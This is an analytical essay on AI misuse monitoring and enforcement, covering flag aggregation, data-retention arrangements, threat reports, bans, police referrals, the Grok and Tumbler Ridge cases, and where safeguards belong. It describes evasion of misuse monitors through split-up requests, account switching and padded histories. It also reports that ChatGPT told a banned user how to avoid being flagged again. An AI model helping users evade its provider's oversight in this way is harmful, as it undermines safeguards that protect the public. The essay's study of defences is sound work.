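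The method also assumes that the parts of a harmful project look at least slightly more suspicious than the user's other requests. If they don't, the monitor may discard the prompts it needs. It must also link all the prompts to the same person, so attackers could avoid it by switching accounts. Brown and colleagues reply that new accounts take time and money to set up and that the switching may itself look unusual. They suggest stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable accounts harder to get.

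### Adding up the evidence

Several weak signs can together make a strong case. Suppose that one user in a million is planning a serious attack, so the odds that a randomly chosen user is a misuser are 1 to 1,000,000. Suppose also that a flag is 1,000 times likelier to come from a misuser than from anyone else. This would be true of a filter that flags half of a misuser's requests and 0.05 per cent of other people's. Each flag then multiplies the odds by 1,000:

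new odds = old odds × 1,000

After one flag, the odds that the user is a misuser are 1 to 1,000, so the user is still almost certainly innocent. After two flags the odds are even, and after three they are 1,000 to 1. A filter can apparently identify a misuser with great confidence after only three flags, even though its individual flags are nearly always mistaken.

The calculation works only if the flags are independent, and they often aren't. The toxicologist mentioned earlier, for example, keeps triggering the same filter.

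Suppose a service has one misuser and a million innocent users, 1,000 of whom are virologists or other specialists. Every day, the filter flags the misuser and all the specialists, and nobody else. After the first day, the provider has narrowed its search to 1,001 people. It learns nothing more on the second day, because the filter flags the same people again.

| Flags | Odds of misuse if flags are independent | Odds if the same people trigger the filter every day |
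| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 30 | 10<sup>84</sup> to 1 | 1 to 1,000 |

A provider that wrongly assumed the flags were independent would be almost certain by the end of the month that every virologist was guilty. Real flags probably fall between the two columns, because people's work varies and filters don't respond the same way every time.

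After the first flag, the provider needs evidence that separates misusers from virologists, such as the user trying to hide their identity or asking how to buy materials without attracting attention. If misusers are 50 times more likely than virologists to show a new sign, seeing it raises the odds of misuse from 1:1,000 to 1:20. A second, unrelated sign of the same strength raises them to 2.5:1. Evidence can also count in the user's favour, such as proof that they work at a vaccine laboratory.

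The provider also has to consider how much each customer uses the service. With a false-flag rate of 0.05 per cent, a company that sends 10,000 requests a month would get about five mistaken flags, even if the flags were independent. Counting flags as a share of all requests would correct for this, but it would also help attackers who pad their history with harmless prompts.

### Who keeps the record

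Storing conversations to look for misuse means storing private information about many innocent people. Banks, hospitals and law firms often chose zero data retention for this reason, and in 2026 AI companies disagreed about whether these customers could keep that option for the strongest models.

On 9 June, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began requiring business customers to accept 30 days of data storage for these models and later ones of similar ability. It deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

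OpenAI instead announced Private Safety Processing on 19 August, the system described earlier for spotting patterns of misuse without retaining the data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the content can stay on computers the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the content, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. When the system finds a problem, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity. The rollout began on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*.

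Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company still argues that detection requires storing data for "a meaningful period of time", but customers can now store that data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search recent traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials.

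The system entered public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system produces a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team whenever it detects a possible threat. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to look up the conversations in its own records. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, Amazon or Google runs the monitoring and the data stays in that company's environment.

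| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who stores the content? | Anthropic, or the cloud company that supplies the model | The customer, or OpenAI with the customer's keys | The customer |
| Who receives flags? | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI by category and severity | The customer |
| Which people can read flagged content? | A few approved reviewers | The customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares it | The customer's staff |
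| Who follows up? | Anthropic | OpenAI and the customer | Mainly the customer |

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that people who send private data to an AI service need to know where the company stores it, for how long, and what it does with it. On the last point, all three arrangements let automated systems process the content of conversations. The two newer ones mainly protect customers from the provider's employees and from theft of data the provider holds.

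Giving the customer the flags works well when the customer is a victim. A bank's security team can quickly find out whether an employee really sent a strange request, and may already be allowed to read the confidential documents involved. But the customer has to pay people to do this, and security teams now have another queue of alerts to deal with (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*).

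The arrangement works badly when the customer is the one misusing the model, because a company set up to commit fraud would receive the warnings about its own fraud. The risk is probably small with the large, regulated companies that helped Anthropic design the system, but it would grow if Anthropic offered the system to customers it knew less about. Keeping each customer's data separate could also make it harder to notice an attacker who uses keys stolen from several companies.

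OpenAI's signal lets it act against a dishonest customer, but with little evidence, and it may have to decide whether to restrict an account without knowing what the customer asked. An innocent customer can clear up a mistake by sharing the conversation, but a law firm may not be free to share it, and OpenAI shouldn't treat the firm's refusal as a sign of guilt.

OpenAI's promise also has exceptions. Under its data policy, OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, after telling them in writing. Its staff may then read content that classifiers have flagged, if OpenAI considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. This seems a reasonable compromise, because it allows a proper investigation without giving staff access to every customer's conversations. However, the warning also gives a guilty customer time to leave.

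It is hard to say how long a provider needs to keep data. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic has never argued that 30 days in particular is necessary, and hasn't disclosed how far back the new monitoring goes. A monitor that covers only one month of requests could miss a project that takes three months. Brown and colleagues' experiment suggests that a provider could compromise by keeping a small number of suspicious requests for longer and deleting everything else sooner.

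Anthropic's actions also cast some doubt on how urgently it needed the data. It had called storage essential, but in September it gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready, accepting less monitoring for a few months. Perhaps the company considered these customers unlikely to cause harm, or perhaps it feared losing them to OpenAI.

### What the threat reports contain

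The public learns about confirmed cases mainly through reports that AI companies publish themselves. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation.

One case involved a Russian-speaking operator whose methods and targets resembled those of Russian state espionage. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI agents to rebuild malware whenever security products detected it. Other cases involved fake dating apps and systems for monitoring dissidents. These accounts are good evidence of such misuse and of how attackers organise it. Microsoft had published its own findings on part of the Russian campaign in July, which gives some outside support for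 Anthropic's account.

The reports are poor evidence of how common misuse is. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI reported disrupting more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but that figure includes only the networks it found.

Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69 per cent had used AI to develop malware or other tools, while only 6.5 per cent had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second.

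This rise might mean that attackers were doing more dangerous things with AI, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. They also studied only those accounts banned by Anthropic that had enough detail to classify. If investigators learned to recognise complex attacks during the year, such attacks would make up a growing share of the sample even if attackers' behaviour hadn't changed.

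The larger problem is that reported numbers leave out undetected cases. Suppose 1,000 criminals use a service each year, and the provider catches 100 in the first year and 300 in the second. The reported number triples although the amount of misuse is the same. If monitoring had become worse, the reported number would have fallen, and the public might have mistaken the drop for a decline in misuse.

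Undetected cases also limit what the reports can show about safeguards. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the September cases, apart from one case of distillation. Fable's strong safeguards may well be part of the reason. But Fable 5 was available for only about two months of the nine-month period, and attackers who avoided detection would not appear in the report. Providers could better estimate how much misuse they miss by paying testers to stage realistic misuse, and they could publish the share that their monitoring detected.

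### From confirmed cases to new filters

Investigations can improve the safeguards that act earlier. Once reviewers have confirmed how an attacker used a model, which can take weeks, developers can train a classifier on similar requests to help block later attempts before the model answers.

Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the riskiest kinds of attacker in their study. Anthropic also expanded its activation probes to cover techniques associated with high risk scores, and began developing ways to detect agents that carry out many steps of an attack by themselves.

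Developers have to check that a new filter doesn't block too many legitimate users. The classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report on Fable 5 had this problem. A confirmed attack shows developers what to catch, but they also need many similar harmless requests to train the classifier to tell the two apart.

Learning from confirmed cases can also leave blind spots. If no monitor detects a method of misuse, there are no confirmed cases of it, so developers don't train new filters to recognise it. Anthropic's risk scores draw partly on its existing classifiers, so they may direct attention towards behaviour those classifiers already recognise. Reports from victims, security companies and outside testers are especially valuable because they can reveal what the provider's own systems have missed.

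Stronger privacy also makes this kind of learning harder. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't use content monitored under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to train its models or classifiers. If a bank discovers that a thief has used its account in a new way, Anthropic may not learn enough to protect other customers unless the bank shares the details.

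## Enforcement after the fact: bans, reports to the police and deterrence

Once reviewers have confirmed misuse, the provider must decide how to respond to the person responsible. Its power to act comes mainly from the rules that users accept when they sign up. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the rules of 30 AI developers and found 127 different restrictions. The rules are legally binding and let the developer punish violations, for instance by limiting how many requests a user can send or by closing the account.

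### What each action can prevent

| Action | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Further misuse by someone who didn't know the rule or was testing it | Misuse by a determined person, who may simply be more careful |
| Throttling (limiting the number of requests) | Misuse that needs volume, such as spam | Harm that takes only a few requests |
| Suspension or ban | Further misuse through that account | Misuse through a new account, another provider or an open-weight model |
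| Sharing intelligence | The same attack on another service or victim | Attacks by people who change their methods |
| Report to the police | A planned crime, if the police can act in time | Crimes by people the police can't find or reach |
| Civil or criminal case | Further crimes by the defendant, and perhaps by others who hear of the case | Anything that happens before the case ends |

Providers share intelligence partly through their threat reports. In its September report, Anthropic included snippets of malicious code and prompts and urged governments and rival companies to look for similar abuse, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026).

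Reports about child sexual abuse are already routine. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 between January and June 2026. They go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US organisation that reviews them and forwards them to the police. OpenAI explains that several reports can concern the same user, so the figure is not a count of offenders. Anthropic (2026) made 15,079 such reports in the same period, about 84 per cent of them because an upload matched a known image. Such a match leaves little doubt that the material is illegal. Threats of violence are much harder to assess, because reviewers have to guess what someone will do next.

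The police can also request user data from the provider. OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. It requires valid legal process before handing over data, except in emergencies where it believes someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

### Stopping one person and deterring others

A ban can stop the same person from continuing and deter other people from starting. Both effects reduce the number of attempts in the earlier formula for expected harm. A ban can stop an offender even if nobody else hears about it, but deterrence works only on people who know about the punishment and believe it could happen to them. Deterrence is also much harder to measure, because people who decide against misusing a system leave no trace in its records.

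Roughly, punishment deters someone who is weighing up the consequences if, in that person's own estimate:

gain from misuse < chance of being caught × cost of the punishment

A ban alone does little to deter serious crime, though it might put off a teenager who relies on the same account for homework. Suppose a fraudster hopes to make $5,000 and sees a 10 per cent chance of being caught. The expected cost is $2 if the only punishment is losing a $20 subscription, but $10,000 if it is a prison sentence that the fraudster would pay $100,000 to avoid.

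Klyman found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies, so users have little basis for estimating their chances of being caught. Disclosing more might improve deterrence, but it would also help attackers avoid detection.

### The argument for punishing afterwards

Lawyers have long debated whether to restrict people in advance or punish them later. In the eighteenth century the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that a free press meant freedom from restraint before publication, but not freedom from punishment afterwards. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *Near v. Minnesota* in 1931. In its opinion, quoted in an account of the case published by the CECC, a US government commission, the court called later punishment "the appropriate remedy" for abuses of press freedom. It would allow bans before publication, known as prior restraint, only in exceptional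 circumstances.

For AI, enforcement after the fact means answering people's questions and punishing those who use the answers to cause harm. This appeals to people whom filters block by mistake, such as toxicologists, who would no longer lose access because of what a poisoner might do. It is also easier to judge whether someone has committed a crime than to predict from a question whether they will.

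The legal analogy is imperfect. The US constitutional rule restrains governments, while an AI company that refuses to answer leaves the user free to find and publish the information elsewhere. A person whom a court punishes for a publication also gets a hearing before an independent judge, whereas a company that bans a user acts as lawmaker, prosecutor and judge. Some legal scholars also doubt that the law should distinguish so sharply between blocking speech beforehand and punishing it afterwards, since a harsh enough punishment can silence people just as effectively.

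The case for relying on later punishment needs four premises:

- someone can identify the offender
- the offender expects to be caught
- the offender has something to lose
- society can bear the harm if it happens once

The last premise is necessary because deterrence sometimes fails, and punishment begins only after it has failed.

### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

Governments face a similar choice in controlling accidents. They can make people pay for the harm they cause (liability) or set safety rules in advance (regulation). *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, by the legal economist Steven Shavell (1984), identifies four considerations in choosing between them: whether the authorities or the people involved know more about the risk, whether those people could pay for the harm, whether they might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

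Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows how some of these fit together. A person spends an amount x on precautions, which lowers the probability p(x) of causing harm h. The best result for society is the one that minimises the total cost:

x + p(x) × h

But someone who faces only liability will minimise:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the chance of being sued after causing harm, and y is the person's total assets. The term min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y, used because nobody can pay more than they have.

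Suppose a person with $100,000 could cause $10 million of harm and would have a 10 per cent chance of being sued for it. If the harm happened, they would expect to pay only $10,000. A $1,000 precaution that lowers the probability of harm by one percentage point is worth $100,000 to society but only $100 to them, so they won't buy it.

Regulation avoids this problem because everyone has to follow the rule. But the regulator doesn't know how risky each person is, so it has to set one standard for all. In Shavell's model, the best single standard suits the average person, so it is too strict for low-risk people and too lax for high-risk ones. An input filter with the same threshold for every user has the same weakness.

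Shavell concludes that regulation is better than liability when people are unlikely to be sued, have few assets or all pose similar risks. Using both is often best, because the threat of liability gives the riskiest people a reason to do more than the rule requires, which allows a looser rule. For AI, this suggests that a provider could relax its filters for customers it can hold responsible. But if people are unlikely enough to be sued or have few enough assets, liability adds nothing to the rule.

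In the model, people cause harm by taking too little care. Someone who misuses AI may want the harm, or profit from it, and needs a stronger deterrent than a careless person does. Prison can be that deterrent even for an offender with no money, but only if the police arrest them.

### How well AI users fit

Providers can most easily identify a business that has a contract and a payment history. A free account may reveal little more than an email address, and a criminal using a stolen API key appears to be the key's owner. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computer has no account. Verified access helps providers identify only the people who apply for it.

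Even an identifiable user may not expect to be caught. Brown and colleagues' experiment showed that monitors have trouble detecting a harmful project when it is split into innocent-looking questions, and a skilled attacker may well know this.

Users vary enormously in how much they have to lose. A software company that depends on a model would suffer badly from a ban. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI banned accounts linked to romance scammers, influence operations and Chinese law enforcement. Foreign officials working for their own government have little reason to fear an American company or the American police. Later punishment can't deter someone who plans to die during an attack.

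Whether society can bear the harm depends on the kind of misuse. A spam campaign is a nuisance that the provider can stop after the first thousand messages, and a bank can sometimes refund a victim of fraud. An epidemic could kill many people before investigators knew where it had started.

Shavell's two remaining considerations partly favour punishment after the fact. Users know their own purposes better than any filter does, and investigators need to study only suspicious cases, whereas a filter must check everything. But the cost advantage has shrunk, because an activation probe can now screen all traffic at very little cost, while human investigations remain expensive.

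Companies that provide AI are easy to find, expect lawsuits, and have much more money than most users, so liability may influence their behaviour more than it influences users' behaviour. Shavell points out, though, that even a large firm can cause more harm than it could pay for.

### Grok's sexualised images

In early January 2026, many users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Researchers found that Grok was producing thousands of these images an hour, according to Nolan (2026).

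X first turned to enforcement. On 3 January its safety team said it would remove illegal content, permanently suspend accounts and work with the authorities where necessary. Anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", according to the statement quoted in Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026). Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) criticised the company for blaming users without announcing any changes to Grok.

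On 9 January X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers. According to TechSpot, this was presumably because subscribers would be less likely to create anything forbidden when X had their personal and credit card details. However, Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that people could still make images without a subscription in the separate Grok app.

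On 14 January X announced a technical block on editing real people into revealing clothing, including for paying subscribers. It also kept its threats to act against users and report them to the police, according to ForkLog's *xAI Restricts Explicit Image Generation on X via Grok*. TechSpot mentioned reports that the block was easy to bypass, and The Washington Times (2026) cited others suggesting that it wasn't yet working.

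Enforcement was poorly suited to this kind of misuse. If Grok produced 3,000 such images an hour and a reviewer needed five minutes for each, X would need 250 reviewers on duty at all times. With fewer reviewers, most users could expect to get away with it. Society can survive a single image of this kind, but the person in it suffers as soon as others see it, and banning the user afterwards can't undo that harm.

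The episode doesn't show how much the threats deterred misuse, because X relied on them alone for less than a week and nobody published a count of images before and after. The pressure on X itself may have been more effective. British ministers had warned that X could face heavy fines or even a block, according to eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery* (2026), and the restrictions followed. Shavell's reasoning would predict this response from a company with a known address and a lot to lose, but the timing doesn't prove that the warnings caused the change.

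### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Over several days in June 2025 she had described scenarios involving gun violence, and an automated system had flagged the account for human review. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by The Decoder. Some wanted to, but the company decided against it.

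At the time, OpenAI referred users to the police only if it saw an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, as The Republic reports. The company says it found no credible or imminent planning in the account. It also worried about reporting too many people. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, the law firm now suing OpenAI for the victims, cites a company statement that unannounced police visits could distress a young person.

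After the ban, she kept using ChatGPT through a second account. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told the Canadian government that the company had a system for recognising banned users who return but discovered the second account only after the police released her name. The American magazine Mother Jones later obtained large parts of both accounts. According to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*, the magazine found that ChatGPT had explained to her why OpenAI flagged the first account and how to avoid being flagged again. OpenAI hasn't told the magazine whether its systems ever flagged the second one.

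The police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting them earlier. DW reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

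#### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had already made its criteria for police referrals more flexible, and that it would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to refer an account. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic reviews of the thresholds that trigger automated flags.

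The basic standard has barely changed. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still refers to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The main difference is how much evidence the company needs before it concludes that such a risk exists. O'Leary doesn't mention whether anyone reviewed earlier bans under the new criteria. Without such a review, the criteria could not have affected accounts that OpenAI had already closed.

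#### Who made the decision

Thirty people who were present at the shooting filed lawsuits in September, after victims' families filed seven in April. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and officials responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that public relations played any part and says the global affairs chief named in the complaints was not involved. No court has settled the matter.

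The province is pursuing legal options and has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). In September, its privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the case. The company is challenging that order in court (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

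#### When to call the police

Deterrence probably had little chance of working in this case, because the attacker killed herself. The ban couldn't stop her either, once she had a new account. A report to the police might have led someone to intervene during the following eight months, but nobody can know whether it would have prevented the shooting, since the police would still have needed grounds to act.

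A lower threshold for reports would alert the police to more future attackers, but also to many more people who will never attack anyone. Suppose that a provider bans 10,000 people a year for violent conversations, and that five of them will go on to attack someone. If it reports all 10,000, the police get 2,000 reports for every real attacker. If stricter criteria select 100 people, including two of the attackers, the police get 50 reports for each attacker but don't hear about the other three. These numbers are invented. OpenAI's public figures don't include how often it reports threats of violence, so outsiders can't tell where its criteria fall between these extremes.

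Missing an attacker is far worse than an unnecessary police visit, which is a reason to accept many mistaken reports. But a visit from armed officers can go badly, especially for someone in a mental health crisis. A specialist team that can check on people discreetly would make a lower threshold for reporting easier to justify.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the case shows the danger of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A legal duty would take the decision away from people with a commercial interest in it. But if penalties applied only to missed threats, companies would have a strong incentive to report almost everyone.

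### Wrongful bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes a page with the number of accounts it bans and the results of appeals. The figures for 2025 come from an earlier edition of that page.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

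Bans rose almost eightfold, but misuse may not have, because the total includes people who broke other terms of service or used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

The number of wrongful bans is also uncertain. It was probably at least about 42,000 in the first half of 2026, but only 3.5 per cent of banned users appealed, and some innocent people surely gave up or opened another account. If 10.6 per cent of all bans were wrong, the total would be about 1.2 million, which is probably too high because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. The higher success rate of appeals might mean Anthropic made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously.

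Providers can correct a wrongful ban only if the appeal gets a proper review. No AI Lockout, a campaign website, calls for a real review, a real reason and a way for people who lose their accounts to regain access. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives users some of these protections. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes an internal complaints process for certain decisions and mentions out-of-court dispute settlement. Review by an outside body is valuable because a company's own reviewers may share the assumptions that led to the ban.

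Banning or reporting someone also requires more evidence about the person than blocking a request. ABC News describes a case in which Anthropic's systems refused to help write a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic acknowledged that such work could lead to better vaccines as well as a more dangerous virus. Refusing was a cautious response to dangerous information, but treating the applicant as a criminal would have required evidence of a harmful purpose, which the application alone doesn't provide.

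Fear of punishment can deter people who have done nothing wrong. A novelist might avoid asking about a murder, and someone troubled by violent thoughts might stop talking about them when a suggestion to seek help could do some good. More flexible criteria for police reports could make this worse, because users can't easily tell what would lead to a report. Klyman warns that strict enforcement can also hinder researchers and limit beneficial uses.

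Preventing banned users from returning also conflicts with privacy. OpenAI says it bans a person's other accounts and tries to detect new ones. Checking identity documents at sign-up would make this more reliable, but hundreds of millions of people would have to give up anonymity so that the company could recognise a much smaller number of offenders.

### Charging for refused requests

Anthropic also bills for some refused requests, which is a much milder deterrent. It says the purpose is to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge is small but certain, and Anthropic doesn't have to investigate users or establish guilt to impose it. The charge therefore deters even users who are confident that nobody will identify them, as long as they pay for their own usage.

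How well a fee for each refused query deters attackers depends on how many attempts they need. Attackers found one serious vulnerability per roughly 53,000 queries against Anthropic's older pair of classifiers. At a hypothetical fee of 2 cents, 53,000 refusals would cost $1,060, which might discourage a hobbyist but not a well-funded group. A biologist whom the filter wrongly blocked 30 times would lose 60 cents, which is annoying but much better than losing the account.

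The charge doesn't deter a thief using a stolen key, because the bill goes to the key's owner. An unexpected bill might at least alert the owner to the theft.

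## Where in the system each safeguard belongs

Bans and fees for refused requests work only through a provider's account system. Trained refusals are part of the model, while email filters and software updates come from companies that may have no dealings with the AI provider. Researchers disagree about how much to rely on the safeguards in each place.

### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that developers can't train misuse out of a model. Whether a text does harm usually depends on who uses it and for what. An attacker can ask for the text without revealing either, so the model lacks the information it needs to judge the request correctly, and more training doesn't supply it. A model that guesses will help some attackers and refuse many innocent people. Defences against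 misuse should therefore mainly sit outside the model, at the points where attackers put its output to use.

Disinformation is one of their examples. Even if a developer trained a model never to write anything false, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of real news and add misleading context afterwards. According to research they cite, true but misleading stories have far more influence on social media than false ones, about 50 times as much in the case of vaccine hesitancy.

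Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They first included sexual images of adults made without consent, but corrected this after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still think developers can reasonably ban all nude images, because refusing to make those is a much smaller loss than refusing to write emails.

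Safeguards outside the model can be run by the provider or by another company, such as an email service or a bank. A provider's filter that reads only the conversation lacks the same context the model does. Account histories and verified credentials supply some of that context, and the other company may have still more.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are systems that use the same model but have different risks, which supports the view that a model has no single level of safety. Safety engineers think about other machines in a similar way. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* treats safety as a context-dependent property of the whole system.

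Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This partly corrects Narayanan and Kapoor, but they already accept exceptions and don't think training models to refuse is useless, so the disagreement is mostly about how many exceptions there are.

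The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* reports an argument on O'Keefe's side that some outputs are harmful in themselves and that the developer can prevent those most efficiently. It still finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling.

### A phishing email and a weapons guide

A phishing email tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text may contain only a deadline and a request to open a document. The harm is in the document, which the model writing the email has no access to. A model that refused to write any such email would also have to refuse ordinary office mail and marketing. The recipient's email service is better placed to stop phishing, because it can check the link, the sender and whether 50,000 other people received the same message.

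If a user says that an email is meant to steal passwords, the model can refuse with almost no harm to innocent users, but this stops only criminals careless enough to reveal their purpose.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same argument to biological weapons. They write that the information is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing the pathogen and spreading it. Most questions an attacker would ask concern synthetic biology in general, so a model that was certain never to help an attacker would have to refuse all bioengineering questions.

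This argument is persuasive for ordinary laboratory questions but much less so for a detailed guide to making a human pathogen more lethal, which Siddiqui and colleagues would forbid in any context. The danger is clear from the guide's content, whatever the user claims, and hardly anyone needs such a guide. Refusing to write it is worthwhile even if an attacker can still get help with general biology.

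The claim that attackers don't need a model's knowledge also looks weaker than it did in 2024. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) separates the question of whether lack of knowledge is what holds attackers back from the question of whether models can supply it. Two physicists once designed a plausible nuclear weapon from published literature alone, but nuclear material is much harder to get than a design. For chemical and biological weapons, many of the materials are readily available and the laboratory work is the difficult part. Rescorla cites evidence that models can outperform experts at answering questions about biological laboratory technique. If that carries over to real laboratories, models could help with some of the steps that Narayanan and Kapoor regarded as the main obstacle.

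Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about the phishing email, while the weapons guide is a good example of what O'Keefe had in mind.

### How Narayanan and Kapoor's position has developed

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes resilience the main answer to catastrophic risks. Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

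*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, defends resilience over nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. The paper calls nonproliferation brittle because that approach relies on a single chokepoint, and notes that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Restricting access might help in the short run by giving defenders time. The paper also acknowledges that resilience requires many public bodies to work together, which the US government does badly.

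By September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were more worried. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they concede that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now call cyberattacks an urgent risk and want the law to make clear that companies are liable for what their AI agents do.

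That essay is mainly about agents that escape their developers' control. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that alignment alone won't prevent such incidents, and that extra investment would probably achieve more if companies spent it on controlling agents. They seem to have changed their minds more about the size of the danger than about where the defences belong.

### Layers that fail together

Defence in depth means using several imperfect safeguards so that one may stop what another misses. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend it because they consider no single kind of control sufficient. How much a second safeguard adds depends on whether it misses the same things as the first:

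chance both miss = chance the first misses × chance the second misses what the first missed

Suppose two filters each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss:

0.10 × 0.10 = 1 per cent

If the second filter misses 80 per cent of the requests that got past the first, they miss:

0.10 × 0.80 = 8 per cent

Two filters that each miss 10 per cent of attacks may miss many of the same ones. If 8 per cent of attacks get past both, an operator who tested each filter separately and multiplied the two miss rates would expect only 1 per cent to succeed. The operator has to test the filters together to measure the overlap.

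Adding a second filter also adds false positives. If each filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless requests and either one can block a request, together they block almost 2 per cent when their mistakes are independent. If the second filter repeats 80 per cent of the first one's mistakes, they block only 1.2 per cent. A second filter that closely resembles the first therefore blocks few additional harmless requests, but it also catches little additional misuse.

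Safeguards tend to fail together when they depend on the same thing. The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of a company that keeps copies of its data in two data centres, both in Miami, where one hurricane can destroy them. Two classifiers trained on the same examples have a similar weakness, as do a trained refusal and an input filter that both judge only the request. Attackers make the problem worse because they keep searching until they find something that gets past every layer.

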